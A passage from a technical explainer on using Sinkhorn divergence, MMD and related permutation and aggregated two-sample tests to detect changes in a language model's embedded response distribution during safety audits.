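| ε | Share of Q that stays in place | Cost of Q to itself | Cost from P to Q | Sinkhorn divergence |
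|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.069 | 0.5 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.566 | 0.5 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.950 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

Researchers often call this subtraction "debiasing". It corrects the definition of the distance, and would be necessary even if we knew both distributions exactly. Correcting for sampling error is a separate step, also called "debiasing".

### When zero means equal

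Subtracting the self-costs guarantees that equal distributions score zero, but a test also needs unequal distributions to score above zero. This is not obvious from the formula, which subtracts two positive numbers from a third. Researchers had assumed or conjectured this property before Feydy and colleagues proved it.

Their theorem requires that the points lie in a bounded region (strictly, a compact space), that the cost not change too steeply from point to point, and that the function exp(−c(x, y)/ε) be a positive universal kernel. A kernel measures the similarity between two points, and with a universal kernel any two unequal distributions differ in their average similarity to some point. Under these conditions S_ε is never negative, and for every ε above zero it equals zero only when P = Q. Half the squared distance is a suitable cost because its kernel is the Gaussian bell curve.

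Peyré's proof reweights each distribution by exp(f/ε), where f is the row term from the distribution's coupling with itself. If the kernel defines lengths and angles, both reweighted distributions have length 1, and S_ε/ε is at least 1 minus their inner product. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 cannot exceed 1, so the divergence cannot be negative. If the divergence is zero and the kernel is universal, the two reweighted distributions must be the same, and so must P and Q. For the example at ε = 1, the lower bound is 0.195 and the true value is 0.217.

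Embedded text easily meets the boundedness condition, because a length limit leaves finitely many possible responses and so finitely many points. But the theorem concerns the distributions of the points, so it does not cover differences that are lost when an embedding gives different responses the same coordinates.

### What happens as ε grows or shrinks

In the example, the divergence falls from almost ½ to 0.025 as ε rises from 0.1 to 10, although P and Q stay the same. By the theorem, it never reaches zero, but a value this small may be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

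Feydy and colleagues give the limit in each direction, and Peyré proves both for continuous costs on a compact space. As ε falls to zero, the entropy charge disappears, the self-costs vanish and the divergence tends to the unregularised cost OT₀, which is ½ in the example. As ε grows without bound, every coupling tends to the independent one, so each of the three costs becomes an average over independent draws:

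S_∞(P, Q) = E c(X, Y) − ½ E c(X, X′) − ½ E c(Y, Y′),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. With half the squared distance as the cost, E c(X, Y) equals half the total variance of P, plus half the total variance of Q, plus half the squared distance between their means. The two self-terms remove exactly the variance parts. What remains is ½‖m_P − m_Q‖², where m_P and m_Q are the mean embeddings, meaning the averages of the embedding vectors under each model. In the example the means agree, so the limit is zero. A method meant to look beyond averages becomes a comparison of averages again if the regularisation is strong enough.

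A short calculation shows more precisely how ε matters. Write each point as its distribution's mean plus a deviation. Expanding the squared distance gives half the squared distance between the means, half the squared distance between the deviations, and a cross term. The deviations average to zero under any coupling, so the cross term always drops out. Therefore

S_ε(P, Q) = ½‖m_P − m_Q‖² + S_ε(P°, Q°),

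where P° and Q° are the same distributions shifted to have mean zero. The first term does not depend on ε at all. If training moved every response by the same amount in the same direction, the divergence would be identical at every setting. The choice of ε affects only how strongly the divergence registers differences in shape.

It also affects which differences in shape count most. Peyré expands the entropic cost in powers of 1/ε. With half the squared distance as the cost, his expansion implies that for large ε

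S_ε(P, Q) ≈ ½‖m_P − m_Q‖² + ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² / (4ε),

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, which record how widely the points spread and in which directions, and ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the example the variances are 0 and 1, which gives 1/(4ε), or 0.025 at ε = 10, in agreement with the table. The next term compares how lopsided the distributions are and shrinks as 1/ε². A strongly regularised divergence therefore registers changes in the mean at full strength, changes in spread weakly and subtler changes hardly at all.

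How strongly a given ε smooths the coupling depends on the scale of the embedding. In the example, ε = 1 is moderate because the crossing cost is 2. If the embedding stretched all distances tenfold, the crossing cost would be 200, and an ε of 1 would barely smooth the coupling. An auditor therefore cannot reuse an ε from a study that used a different embedding, and choosing one for a test is a separate problem.

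Even with strong regularisation, however, the divergence would be less limited than an average safety score, because the mean embedding has several hundred coordinates and the harm rate is a single number. In the phishing example, the mean embedding would move if the embedding placed mild and severe responses in different regions, and the divergence would then stay positive even as ε grew without limit. In that limit, the divergence would miss only changes that balance out in every coordinate of the embedding, such as a move from uniformly moderate responses to an even mixture of milder and worse ones, or a loss of variety around the same centre.

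This loss also comes from squaring the distance. With plain distance, c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖, the example's divergence falls only from 1 to ½ as ε increases. The limit is half the energy distance, which is the statistic used in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* and is zero only when the distributions are equal. But Agarwal and Luedtke define and analyse their test with the squared cost, so their guarantees may not hold if an auditor switches to plain distance.

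### Comparison with maximum mean discrepancy

The main alternative to transport is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which needs no coupling. It starts from a kernel k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two points, often the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

If the two distributions are equal, responses from different models are as similar on average as responses from the same model, and MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal, as is the Sinkhorn divergence. Feydy and colleagues found that a Sinkhorn divergence took 20 to 50 times as long to compute as MMD, although the computing time for both grows with the square of the sample size.

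The large-ε limit of the Sinkhorn divergence is also half a squared MMD, with kernel −c. Feydy and colleagues give this kernel, and the calculation with means and variances above agrees with it, but Agarwal and Luedtke give exp(−c/ε) instead. As ε grows, exp(−c/ε) tends to 1 for every pair of points, so the MMD with that kernel tends to zero even for distributions with different means. Multiplying this squared MMD by ε/2 would restore the correct limit. A reader who took the limit to be an ordinary Gaussian MMD would wrongly expect it to detect changes in spread.

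MMD is poor at measuring how far apart two distributions are once they are well separated. Agarwal and Luedtke illustrate this with a two-dimensional version of the two-point example. The control distribution is a single Gaussian cloud centred at the origin, and the treatment distribution is an even mixture of two such clouds, centred at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin. The average treatment effect is zero however far apart the treatment clouds are. As they move outwards, MMD rises and then levels off, while the Sinkhorn divergence keeps growing.

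MMD levels off because, once the clouds are far from the origin, the similarity between a treated and an untreated point is already close to zero, and moving the clouds further away cannot reduce it by much. In the two-point example with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−½‖x − y‖²), placing the points of Q at ±1, ±3 and ±10 gives a squared MMD of 0.35, 1.48 and 1.50. The corresponding Sinkhorn divergences at ε = 1 are 0.22, 4.15 and 49.65. An auditor would learn more from the Sinkhorn values about how much worse responses had become, as long as distance in the embedding reflected severity.

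Deciding whether anything has changed is a different task, and a larger divergence does not by itself make it easier. Multiplying a test statistic by 1,000 would also multiply its values for an unchanged model, and therefore the rejection threshold, by 1,000, so every p-value would stay the same. Power depends on how large the statistic is compared with its usual variation when nothing has changed. MMD also levels off only where the distributions barely overlap, and almost any reasonable test would reject there.

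The raw size of the Sinkhorn divergence or MMD reveals little, as Agarwal and Luedtke's results show. In their simulation with equal means and different covariances, the Sinkhorn value was about 16 times the MMD value for the smallest change they list and about 15 times for a change four times as strong. The two measures grew almost in proportion over that range, so the larger Sinkhorn values carried little extra information about the size of the change. On the microscopy images, the Sinkhorn divergence was about 2 and MMD about 0.005 when treatment nearly always succeeded. Yet the MMD test had slightly higher power. Part of that advantage may be spurious, because the MMD test also gave false alarms about 11% of the time at a nominal 5% level, and a test that rejects too often when nothing has changed will usually reject more often when something has.

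## From an estimated divergence to a p-value

The Sinkhorn divergence between two identical output distributions is zero, but an auditor has only two finite samples of responses. The divergence between the samples is almost always positive, even if the model has not changed. To get a p-value, the auditor needs to know how large the divergence tends to be by chance alone.

### Why an unchanged model scores above zero

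If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, one batch of 100 responses might contain 47 of the second answer and the next batch 55. With an embedding that places the answers at −1 and +1, the Sinkhorn divergence between these batches is positive even though the model has not changed. No other pair of batches can offset this value, because the divergence is never negative. Chance differences in harm rates do average out, since they are positive as often as they are negative.

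Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, measured this effect for the Wasserstein distance, which is the unregularised transport cost with plain distance. If two people each flip a fair coin 100 times, and heads and tails are one unit apart, the distance between their results averages about 0.056. The true distance is zero. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the average is roughly

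√(2/π) × √( θ(1 − θ)(1/n + 1/m) ),

so halving the bias takes four times as many flips.

The bias gets worse as the data become more complex. Hung cites a known result that the error of an empirical Wasserstein distance shrinks only as n^(−1/D) in D dimensions, for D above 2, where n is the sample size. Halving the error in three dimensions can therefore take eight times as much data. If there are far more possible outcomes than observations, and all outcomes are equally far apart, two samples from the same distribution will be almost as far apart as possible, which is why exact matching of text responses fails.

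Hung warns against two shortcuts. The first is to put an error bar around the distance with an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples each batch with replacement. The two batches already differ by chance, and resampling reproduces that difference, so the error bar can exclude zero even when nothing has changed. The second is to split the old sample in half and use the distance between the halves as the noise level. The halves are noisier because they are smaller than the samples in the real comparison. In the coin example, if both models supply the same number of responses, this noise level is about 41% too high, so the auditor will miss real changes.

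The same thing happens to the Sinkhorn divergence. For the two-answer model with ε = 1 and batches of 100, the raw entropic cost between batches averages about 0.58. Subtracting half of each batch's cost to itself removes about 0.56, and the remaining 0.018 is sampling error. This error would vanish if the samples were infinitely large. Removing it from finite samples takes an estimator correction, the other step that researchers call "debiasing".

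### The null distribution

The null distribution is the distribution of the test statistic when the two models are the same. It is approximately normal for most familiar statistics but not for the Sinkhorn divergence, and Bigot, Cazelles and Papadakis (2019) explain why in *Central limit theorems for entropy-regularized optimal transport on finite spaces*. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the distributions are equal. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, so a small sampling error has no first-order effect, and the leading effect depends on the error squared.

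Sampling errors shrink as 1/√n, so their squares shrink as 1/n. The right multiplier for the divergence is therefore n, or nm/(n + m) for samples of n and m responses. Multiplying by √n, as for an average, would leave a quantity that still shrinks to zero.

The two-answer model shows the whole argument in one line. Let d be the difference between the two batches in the share of answers at +1. Expanding the divergence to second order gives

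S_ε ≈ ε sinh(2/ε) d²,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At ε = 1 this is about 3.63d². The difference d is roughly normal, so d² is a multiple of a squared standard normal variable, which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Such a variable exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 100 responses from each model, the 5% threshold for the divergence is therefore about 0.070, which corresponds to a gap of 14 percentage points between the shares. An ordinary comparison of two proportions has the same threshold. The transport test gains nothing here, because two distributions on the same two points can differ in only one way.

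Embedded responses can differ in many ways at once, and each contributes its own squared error. The limit is then a weighted sum,

(nm/(n + m)) S_ε → ½ Σ λ_j N_j²,

where the N_j are independent standard normal variables. Each weight λ_j combines how much chance variation there is in one direction with how strongly the divergence responds to it. Bigot and colleagues proved this for distributions on finitely many points, with an extra technical condition when both distributions are unknown. *Weak limits of entropy regularized Optimal Transport; potentials, plans and divergences* (2022) gives an explicit limit for more general distributions. The first-order effect also disappears with some less smooth costs, according to *Weak Limits for Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport* (2023), so switching away from squared distance would not restore a normal distribution.

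This fast shrinkage is good for power. In *An Improved Central Limit Theorem and Fast Convergence Rates for Entropic Transportation*, del Barrio, González Sanz and colleagues (2023) proved that for bounded data the expected divergence between a sample and its own source is at most a constant divided by n. They point out that the thresholds of order 1/√n in an earlier proposal for a related test were needlessly high.

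The weights depend on the unknown distribution, so there is no standard table of critical values. When the weights are scaled so that the sum of λ_j N_j² has mean 1, its 5% threshold is 3.84 if only one weight is nonzero, but 1.24 if there are 100 equal nonzero weights. An auditor therefore has to estimate the threshold from the data. The ordinary bootstrap fails here because the first-order effect is zero. Bigot and colleagues used a modified bootstrap that worked in their experiments, but it had no proof in their setting. *Limit Theorems for Entropic Optimal Transport Maps and the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2022) shows that resampling fewer observations than the original sample contains works as the sample grows, though the auditor has to choose how many.

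### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids the weights altogether. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the divergence between the n old responses and the m new ones.
2. Pool all the responses, then label n of them "old" and the other m "new" at random.
3. Recalculate the divergence using the random labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the shuffles whose divergence is at least as large as the original. Call this count b.
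5. Report p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

If 19 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the original divergence, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. The added 1 counts the original labelling, which is also one of the possible labellings, so 999 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.001.

The test is exact because of a property called exchangeability. If the two models have the same output distribution and the responses are independent, then given the pooled responses, every way of assigning the labels "old" and "new" is equally likely. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) states the null hypothesis as the condition that reordering the pooled sample leaves its distribution unchanged. Under this condition, the original divergence is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, apart from ties, so it falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

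This argument works for any test statistic and any number of observations, as *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) notes. The upward bias in the estimated divergence is not a problem, because the shuffled divergences have it too. Subtracting the self-costs can change the p-value because they change with every shuffle, whereas subtracting a constant would not.

The auditor must keep the labels out of every other choice. They can set ε from the median distance in the pooled sample, since shuffling leaves the pool unchanged. If they instead choose the ε that best separates the old model from the new one, they must repeat that choice for every shuffle. Repeated responses to one prompt can also break exchangeability, because they tend to resemble each other.

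Simulation results are consistent with the theory. Hung ran 1,000 comparisons of samples from the same distribution in each of three settings, with 500 shuffles per comparison. At a nominal 5% level, the Wasserstein test gave false alarms 4.4%, 4.8% and 5.1% of the time. Hung did not try permutation with the Sinkhorn divergence, since the same argument covers it, but did try a bootstrap that draws both samples with replacement from the pool, which loses the guarantee that shuffling provides. Its false alarm rate was 3.4% on continuous data and 7.5% on data resembling a survey with 729 possible answers. Both rates fall outside the range of about 3.7% to 6.4% that simulation noise would explain.

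A test with the correct false-alarm rate can still miss real changes. Hung also compared two-humped distributions with the same centre, moving the humps further apart in the second sample. A model's behaviour might change in a similar way if its responses went from uniformly moderate to a mixture of milder and worse ones. The Wasserstein test detected the smallest change 7.8% of the time, hardly more than its false-alarm rate, and the largest 78.4% of the time.

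### The corrected estimator

Agarwal and Luedtke take another route. They correct the estimate itself and then calculate a threshold from the estimated weights, without shuffling. Their method splits the data in two. One half provides an initial estimate P̂ of the distribution that generated the data, and the other half, z₁ to z_n, corrects it:

S̄ = S(P̂) + (1/n) Σ D₁(z_i) + (1/(2n(n − 1))) Σ D₂(z_i, z_j), with the last sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

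S(P̂) is the divergence calculated from the initial estimate. D₁, the first-order influence function, measures how quickly the divergence would change if P̂ gave slightly more weight to data like z_i. D₂ captures the curvature by doing the same for pairs of observations. The formula works like a Taylor expansion from the estimate towards the true distribution. To avoid wasting data, Agarwal and Luedtke recommend repeating the calculation with the two halves swapped and combining the results.

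The first-order correction alone is not enough for a test, because D₁ is zero when the distributions are equal. The second-order term supplies a usable null distribution, and it also removes the upward bias. Pairing an observation with itself would always add a positive amount, like squaring a number, and the sum leaves those pairs out. When the models are the same, the limit is

nS̄ → Σ (λ_j/2)(N_j² − 1).

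A squared standard normal variable averages 1, so each term now averages zero and the estimate can be negative. This estimator correction is in addition to the self-cost subtraction already in S.

To find the threshold, the method calculates D₂ for every pair of observations and puts the values in an n × n table. The eigenvalues of this table, divided by n, estimate the weights λ_j. The method then draws random normal values for the N_j many times, and the 95th percentile of the simulated sums is the 5% threshold. Agarwal and Luedtke's theorem has λ_j/2, but their description of the simulation omits the ½. Code that followed the description literally would double the threshold and cut the false-alarm rate to about 1% if a single weight dominated, and further if many weights mattered. Their reported rates near 5% suggest that their own code includes the ½.

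The proof assumes, among other things, that outcomes lie in a bounded region, as embedded text does, and that ε stays fixed as the sample grows. In the two-answer example with ε = 0.1 and batches of 100, the second-order formula predicts an average divergence of about 121,000, although no two distributions on those points can have a divergence above 2. The formula is correct in the limit, but it would need an enormous sample to apply here because ε is tiny compared with the gap between the answers. Embedded responses that fall into tight, widely separated clusters could cause the same problem, and Agarwal and Luedtke warn of numerical instability from very large eigenvalues.

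The remaining assumptions concern "nuisance" estimates, which are estimates of quantities that the method needs but that aren't of interest in themselves. Broadly, their errors must shrink at about the rate n^(−1/3), so that eight times as much data at least halves them. Even then, the guarantee is only asymptotic. The false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, but the theorem gives no bound for a sample of 300 responses.

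### What changes when the evaluator assigns the prompts

The method uses nuisance estimates because Agarwal and Luedtke designed it for observational data. Doctors, for example, may give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, so comparing treated with untreated patients would mix up the drug's effect with the severity of the illness. The method instead compares the outcomes everyone would have had with the drug and without it. This requires estimating each patient's chance of treatment, called the propensity score, and modelling how outcomes depend on treatment and the patient's characteristics. The leading error term depends on the product of the errors in these two estimates, so each can be fairly inaccurate as long as that product is small.

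In a safety audit, the prompt corresponds to the patient, the choice of model to the treatment, and the embedded response to the outcome. An auditor who has only chat logs from before and after an update has the same problem as the doctor. If users started asking harder questions after the update, the responses would change even if the model had not, and a permutation test would reject the null hypothesis. The observational method could adjust for the prompts, but only if the logs record everything that affected both the choice of model and the response. Each kind of prompt must also have had a real chance of reaching either model. For example, questions about an event that happened after the update could not have reached the old model.

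An evaluator who runs both models can avoid all this by flipping a coin to decide which model answers each prompt. The propensity score is then exactly ½, so its error is zero, and the product of errors is zero however poor the model of the responses is. The evaluator can even drop that model and compare two plain samples. The estimate P̂ then consists of the observed responses, and its error, in the sense the proof requires, shrinks as 1/√n, which is fast enough. A good model of how responses depend on prompts may still reduce noise, but the test is valid without one.

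Random assignment also makes the labels exchangeable, so a permutation test is exact at any sample size. This makes it the safer choice for a controlled audit, and it is as easy to run with the corrected estimator as with the simple one. The eigenvalue method is faster, though a well-equipped laboratory could run either. For 1,000 responses, the slowest step of the eigenvalue method takes on the order of n³ operations, or a billion, while 500 shuffles with 100 rounds of the Sinkhorn algorithm each would take roughly 50 billion.

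### Comparing transport maps

Ma and colleagues use entropic transport to move a common reference distribution onto each sample separately, rather than moving one sample onto the other, and then compare the two transports. The reference is uniform over a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin.

Entropic transport spreads the mass at each reference point u over many responses. Averaging those destinations gives a single location, T_P(u) for the old model and T_Q(u) for the new one. The function T_P is the entropic transport map. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two maps, averaged over the ball and scaled up:

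(nm/(n + m)) × average over u of ‖T_P(u) − T_Q(u)‖².

Ma and colleagues prove that for bounded data and a fixed ε, the two maps agree only if P = Q, so averaging the destinations does not hide a difference between the distributions. When P = Q, the statistic again tends to a weighted sum of chi-squared variables with unknown weights.

The test sets its threshold with a weighted bootstrap. This gives each response a random positive weight with an average of 1 and recalculates both maps from the weighted samples. It then subtracts the original map from each new one, takes the difference between the two results, squares it and averages the square over the ball. Repeating this several hundred times gives the threshold. This bootstrap works where the ordinary one fails because the subtraction removes the chance difference between the original samples before squaring. Its guarantee is asymptotic,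 like that of the eigenvalue method.

In simulations across 36 combinations of distribution, sample size and dimension, the false-alarm rates were close to the nominal 5% level, ranging from 3.5% to 6.7%. The highest rate came from the smallest samples (100 per group) in the highest dimension (10).

Using 200 observations per group, Ma and colleagues also compared their test with several others, including a Sinkhorn divergence test with 300 permutations. This Sinkhorn test uses a single ε and no estimator correction, making it the simplest version an auditor might use. Its false-alarm rates ranged from 3.4% to 6.3%. The table shows how often four of the tests detected changes in spread or correlation that left the mean unchanged.

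| Change from a standard Gaussian | Dimensions | Energy distance | MMD | Sinkhorn | Map-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 to 1.2 | 2 | 37% | 57% | 58% | 61% |
| Standard deviation 1 to 1.2 | 5 | 63% | 80% | 65% | 41% |
| Correlation 0 to 0.4 | 2 | 16% | 30% | 72% | 73% |
| Correlation 0 to 0.2 | 5 | 13% | 19% | 72% | 56% |

The Sinkhorn test found each of the four changes more than half the time with only 200 observations per group, while a comparison of means would have missed them all. It was far better than the energy distance at detecting changes in correlation. But MMD was better at detecting the change in spread in five dimensions, so the best test depends on the kind of change.

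The map-based test did best when the whole distribution moved in one direction. For the other kinds of change, it had slightly more power than the Sinkhorn test in two dimensions and clearly less in five. The power experiments stopped at five dimensions, but text embeddings usually have hundreds. The map-based test runs faster than a Sinkhorn test with permutations, and it shows where the distributions differ. When Ma and colleagues moved a two-dimensional distribution along its first coordinate, that coordinate accounted for 99% of the statistic. The choice of statistic made little difference on the bicycle-hire records, where the map-based, Sinkhorn and MMD tests all rejected in 25 of 30 subsamples with 500 rides per group.

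## Combining tests over several regularisation strengths

The tests in the last section each used a single value of ε. An auditor has to choose that value without knowing how the model has changed, and a value that works well for one kind of change can work poorly for another. Agarwal and Luedtke therefore propose running their test at several values and combining the results. They call the combined test STEAgg, where STE stands for "Sinkhorn treatment effect".

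### Why no single ε suits every change

Suppose the embedded responses follow a standard Gaussian distribution in ten dimensions. When nothing has changed, the scaled Sinkhorn divergence behaves like the weighted sum of squared normal variables from the last section. Ten terms of that sum respond to changes in the mean, one for each dimension. Another 55 respond to changes in spread or correlation, 220 to changes in lopsidedness, and so on through polynomials of every degree k. For this distribution, Agarwal and Luedtke's second-order formula gives each term of degree k the weight

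ε ρᵏ / (1 − ρ²ᵏ), with ρ = (√(ε² + 4) − ε) / 2.

Here ρ is the correlation between starting point and destination in the distribution's coupling with itself. For k = 1 the weight is 1 at every ε, because ε does not affect how the divergence responds to a shift in the mean.

Lowering ε from 10 to 1 raises the weight of the spread terms from 0.10 to 0.45, so a small change in spread registers about 4.6 times as strongly. It also raises the weights of thousands of higher-degree terms that contribute only noise, which makes the statistic's standard deviation for an unchanged model 3.6 times as large. Overall, the change in spread stands out about 1.3 times as clearly. A shift in the mean stands out less than a third as clearly, because its signal stays the same while the noise grows. The better ε therefore depends on whether the spread or the mean has changed.

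Other tests also have a parameter whose best value depends on the change being tested for. The tests in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* have their own regularisation parameter, and in one experiment its best value was 1 for a faint change and about 0.001 for a strong one. MMD requires choosing the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Narrow kernels are better at finding local differences and wide ones at global differences.

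The median heuristic, a common default, sets the bandwidth or ε from the median distance between pooled observations. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, note that this gives low power when the distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. That could easily happen in a safety audit whose prompts cover many topics, because the median distance may mostly reflect differences between topics, while a mild and a severe response on the same topic lie much closer together.

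### Why the best p-value is misleading

Trying five values of ε and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate, just as testing many prompt categories separately does. Five independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

The tests all use the same responses, so they are not independent. In the model with only two possible answers, the statistic at every ε is roughly a multiple of the same squared gap, so all five tests give nearly the same result and the false-alarm rate stays near 5%. In the ten-dimensional example, the statistics at ε = 1 and ε = 10 have a correlation of only 0.35, so trying both adds false alarms.

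Running each of the five tests at 1% would control the overall false-positive rate, but it loses power when the tests are correlated. Choosing ε on half of the responses and testing on the other half leaves less data for the test. It is better to work out how the results vary together and base the correction on that.

### The aggregated statistic

STEAgg calculates the corrected statistic T_ε at each value of ε and divides it by q_ε, an estimated upper quantile of its own null distribution. The aggregated statistic is the largest ratio:

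T_agg = max over ε of T_ε / q_ε.

The division puts the results for each ε on a common scale. Without it, the maximum would usually come from the ε with the largest raw values, even if another ε gave stronger evidence.

If each q_ε is a 95% quantile, each ratio exceeds 1 about 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and the largest of several generally exceeds 1 more often. The threshold therefore has to come from the null distribution of the maximum. Agarwal and Luedtke derive the limit of that distribution but don't explain how to calculate its quantile. Their derivation suggests a method, because all the statistics depend on the same random values in the limit. An auditor could draw one random normal value per observation, use that set to simulate the null statistic at every ε, record the largest ratio, and repeat this thousands of times. Drawing a new set for each ε would lose the dependence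 between the tests.

Agarwal and Luedtke prove that T_agg converges to this limit when nothing has changed, so a threshold from the limit gives a false-alarm rate that approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. The proof requires a fixed, finite list of ε values and the conditions of the single test at each of them. They also prove that power tends to 1 against any fixed difference, because every ratio then grows without bound, so their maximum does too. The test at each single ε has the same property, so any advantage of aggregation has to appear at finite sample sizes.

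### Control at finite sample sizes

Agarwal and Luedtke modelled STEAgg on MMDAgg, the test that Schrab and colleagues developed to combine MMD tests over many bandwidths. MMDAgg shuffles the labels to get a p-value for each bandwidth, and rejects if any p-value falls below a common cutoff. The cutoff is the largest value that keeps the overall rejection rate in a second batch of shuffles at or below 5%. With five bandwidths, the cutoff stays near 5% if the tests overlap almost completely and falls to about 1% if they are nearly independent. An auditor who expects certain bandwidths to matter more can use weights to give them larger cutoffs.

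Schrab and colleagues prove that MMDAgg's false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level for any sample size and any kind of data. They also prove that its power is close to the best possible. The smallest difference that any test can reliably detect depends on how smooth the difference between the two densities is, which nobody knows in advance. MMDAgg doesn't need the smoothness as an input, and it still matches the best rate, except that the total sample size N is replaced by N / ln ln N. For 2,000 responses, ln ln N is about 2, so, ignoring constants, not knowing the right bandwidth reduces power about as much as losing half the data. The power theorem assumes that the data have densities, but embedded text doesn't have one because it falls on a finite set of points.

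In the experiments, adding kernels did not reduce the test's power, even with 12,000 of them. Dividing the 5% level equally among 12,000 tests would have required at least one p-value of about 0.000004 or less to reject the null hypothesis.

Theorists have proved similar results for kernel tests with a regularisation parameter. *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2022) combines tests over both kernels and regularisation values. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that with a single suitable kernel, on the order of log N regularisation values are enough for near-optimal power. These parameters play a different role from ε, so the theorems do not transfer to the Sinkhorn divergence. They do make it plausible that a short list of ε values would suffice.

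Taking the maximum may not be the best way to combine the settings, because it uses only the strongest result, even when several settings each show moderate evidence. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) instead pools the evidence from all the kernels with a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlations between them. In its experiments, this method had more power than MMDAgg against a range of changes, including mixtures.

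### A permutation version for the Sinkhorn divergence

An evaluator who assigns prompts to the two models at random can get the same finite-sample control with the Sinkhorn divergence. The main requirement is to use the same shuffles for every ε:

1. Calculate the Sinkhorn divergence between the old and new responses at each ε.
2. Shuffle the labels B times, and recalculate the divergence at every ε for each shuffle.
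3. At each ε, rank the original labelling and the B shuffles together, and give each of the B + 1 labellings a p-value from its rank.
4. For each labelling, keep the smallest of its p-values.
5. Report the share of the B + 1 labellings whose smallest p-value is no larger than that of the original.

For example, suppose five values of ε give p-values of 0.030, 0.012, 0.020, 0.150 and 0.400. The smallest is 0.012. If the smallest p-value is also 0.012 or less in 41 of 999 shuffles, the overall p-value is (41 + 1)/1,000 = 0.042, and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Multiplying the smallest p-value by five would have given 0.060, which is above the 5% threshold.

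Like a permutation test with one ε, the test is exact if the labels are exchangeable, because it treats the original labelling and the B shuffles alike. This argument would fail if each ε had its own shuffles, because the original results at different ε would all come from one labelling, while the shuffled results would come from several.

As with a single ε, no other choice can depend on the labels, including the list of ε values and the rule for stopping the Sinkhorn algorithm. The auditor cannot drop a small ε merely because the algorithm failed at that value on the original labels.

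The test's power also tends to 1 for any fixed difference that the embedding preserves. As the samples grow, both halves of a shuffled sample approach the same mixture of old and new responses, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero. At every ε, the divergence under the original labelling approaches a positive number, so that labelling eventually ranks first. This argument does not show how many responses the test needs.

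### What the experiments tested

Agarwal and Luedtke's simulations use two-dimensional Gaussian outcomes and three covariates. The covariates affect who receives the treatment but not the outcome, so the simulations resemble a controlled comparison more than a confounded one. In one experiment, treatment shifts the mean. In the other, it changes the correlation between two directions but not the mean or total variance. The Sinkhorn and MMD tests both approached the 5% false-alarm rate and full power as the sample grew, over 1,000 repetitions. These results use a single ε set by the median heuristic.

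The aggregated test appears only in an appendix, which repeats the equal-means experiment with ε at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the median value. The power of the single-ε tests rose with ε, peaked near the median and then fell. Agarwal and Luedtke attribute the loss at small ε to numerical instability and the loss at large ε to oversmoothing. They plot the aggregated test alongside the others but do not discuss whether it gained or lost power, and they recommend the median heuristic as the practical default. Because that default was already about right in this experiment, aggregation had little room to improve power. A fairer trial would include changes at scales far from the median distance.

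The false-alarm rate was also higher at smaller values of ε. This could raise the error rate of STEAgg as a whole, because a single setting that rejects too often can supply the maximum. The permutation version avoids this problem by using the shuffles to estimate how often each setting produces large values.

The image experiment is closer to a safety audit because it uses embeddings. Agarwal and Luedtke passed microscope images of tissue with and without metastatic cancer through an image-recognition network, then reduced each embedding to its first ten principal components, the ten directions in which the embeddings vary most. They assigned every untreated diseased patient an image with cancer, and treatment replaced it with a cancer-free image with some probability. Each repetition used 10,000 observations, half for the initial estimates and half for the corrections.

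The false-alarm rates given earlier, 4% for the Sinkhorn test and about 11% for the MMD version, come from runs with the probability of success set to almost zero. Over 1,000 repetitions, chance would move a true 5% rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so the Sinkhorn result is consistent with 5% and the MMD result is not. The MMD version also estimated its threshold from a fitted model of the data. In a controlled audit with random assignment, an auditor could set the threshold using shuffles instead, so this result does not count against MMD in that setting.

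The experiment provides little evidence about whether the test can detect changes that an average misses. Treatment altered the share of images that showed cancer, so a pathologist could have detected the effect by labelling each image and comparing the two percentages. The corresponding change in a language model would be a fall in the harm rate.

### Rival tests

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* compares the two distributions through the ratio of their densities instead of the distance between responses. Its permutation test combines several kernels and regularisation values by taking a soft maximum of the statistics for each shuffle. Another version, f-Agg, combines several kinds of divergence. The false-alarm guarantee holds at any sample size. The power theorems cover the test with a single regularisation value and assume, among other things, that the density ratio is smooth.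 Even in the best case they cover, the smallest divergence the test is guaranteed to detect shrinks only as N^(−1/6), where N is the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

The tests did much better in practice than that worst-case guarantee. With 500 samples from each distribution, f-Agg was second only to MMD at detecting smooth ripples in a uniform distribution, a problem on which MMD is provably near-optimal. With 1,000 samples, one of the density-ratio tests was better than MMD at finding a narrow spike in a smoothly decaying distribution. An auditor looking for a small cluster of unusual responses might therefore prefer that density-ratio test to one based on average similarity, such as MMD.

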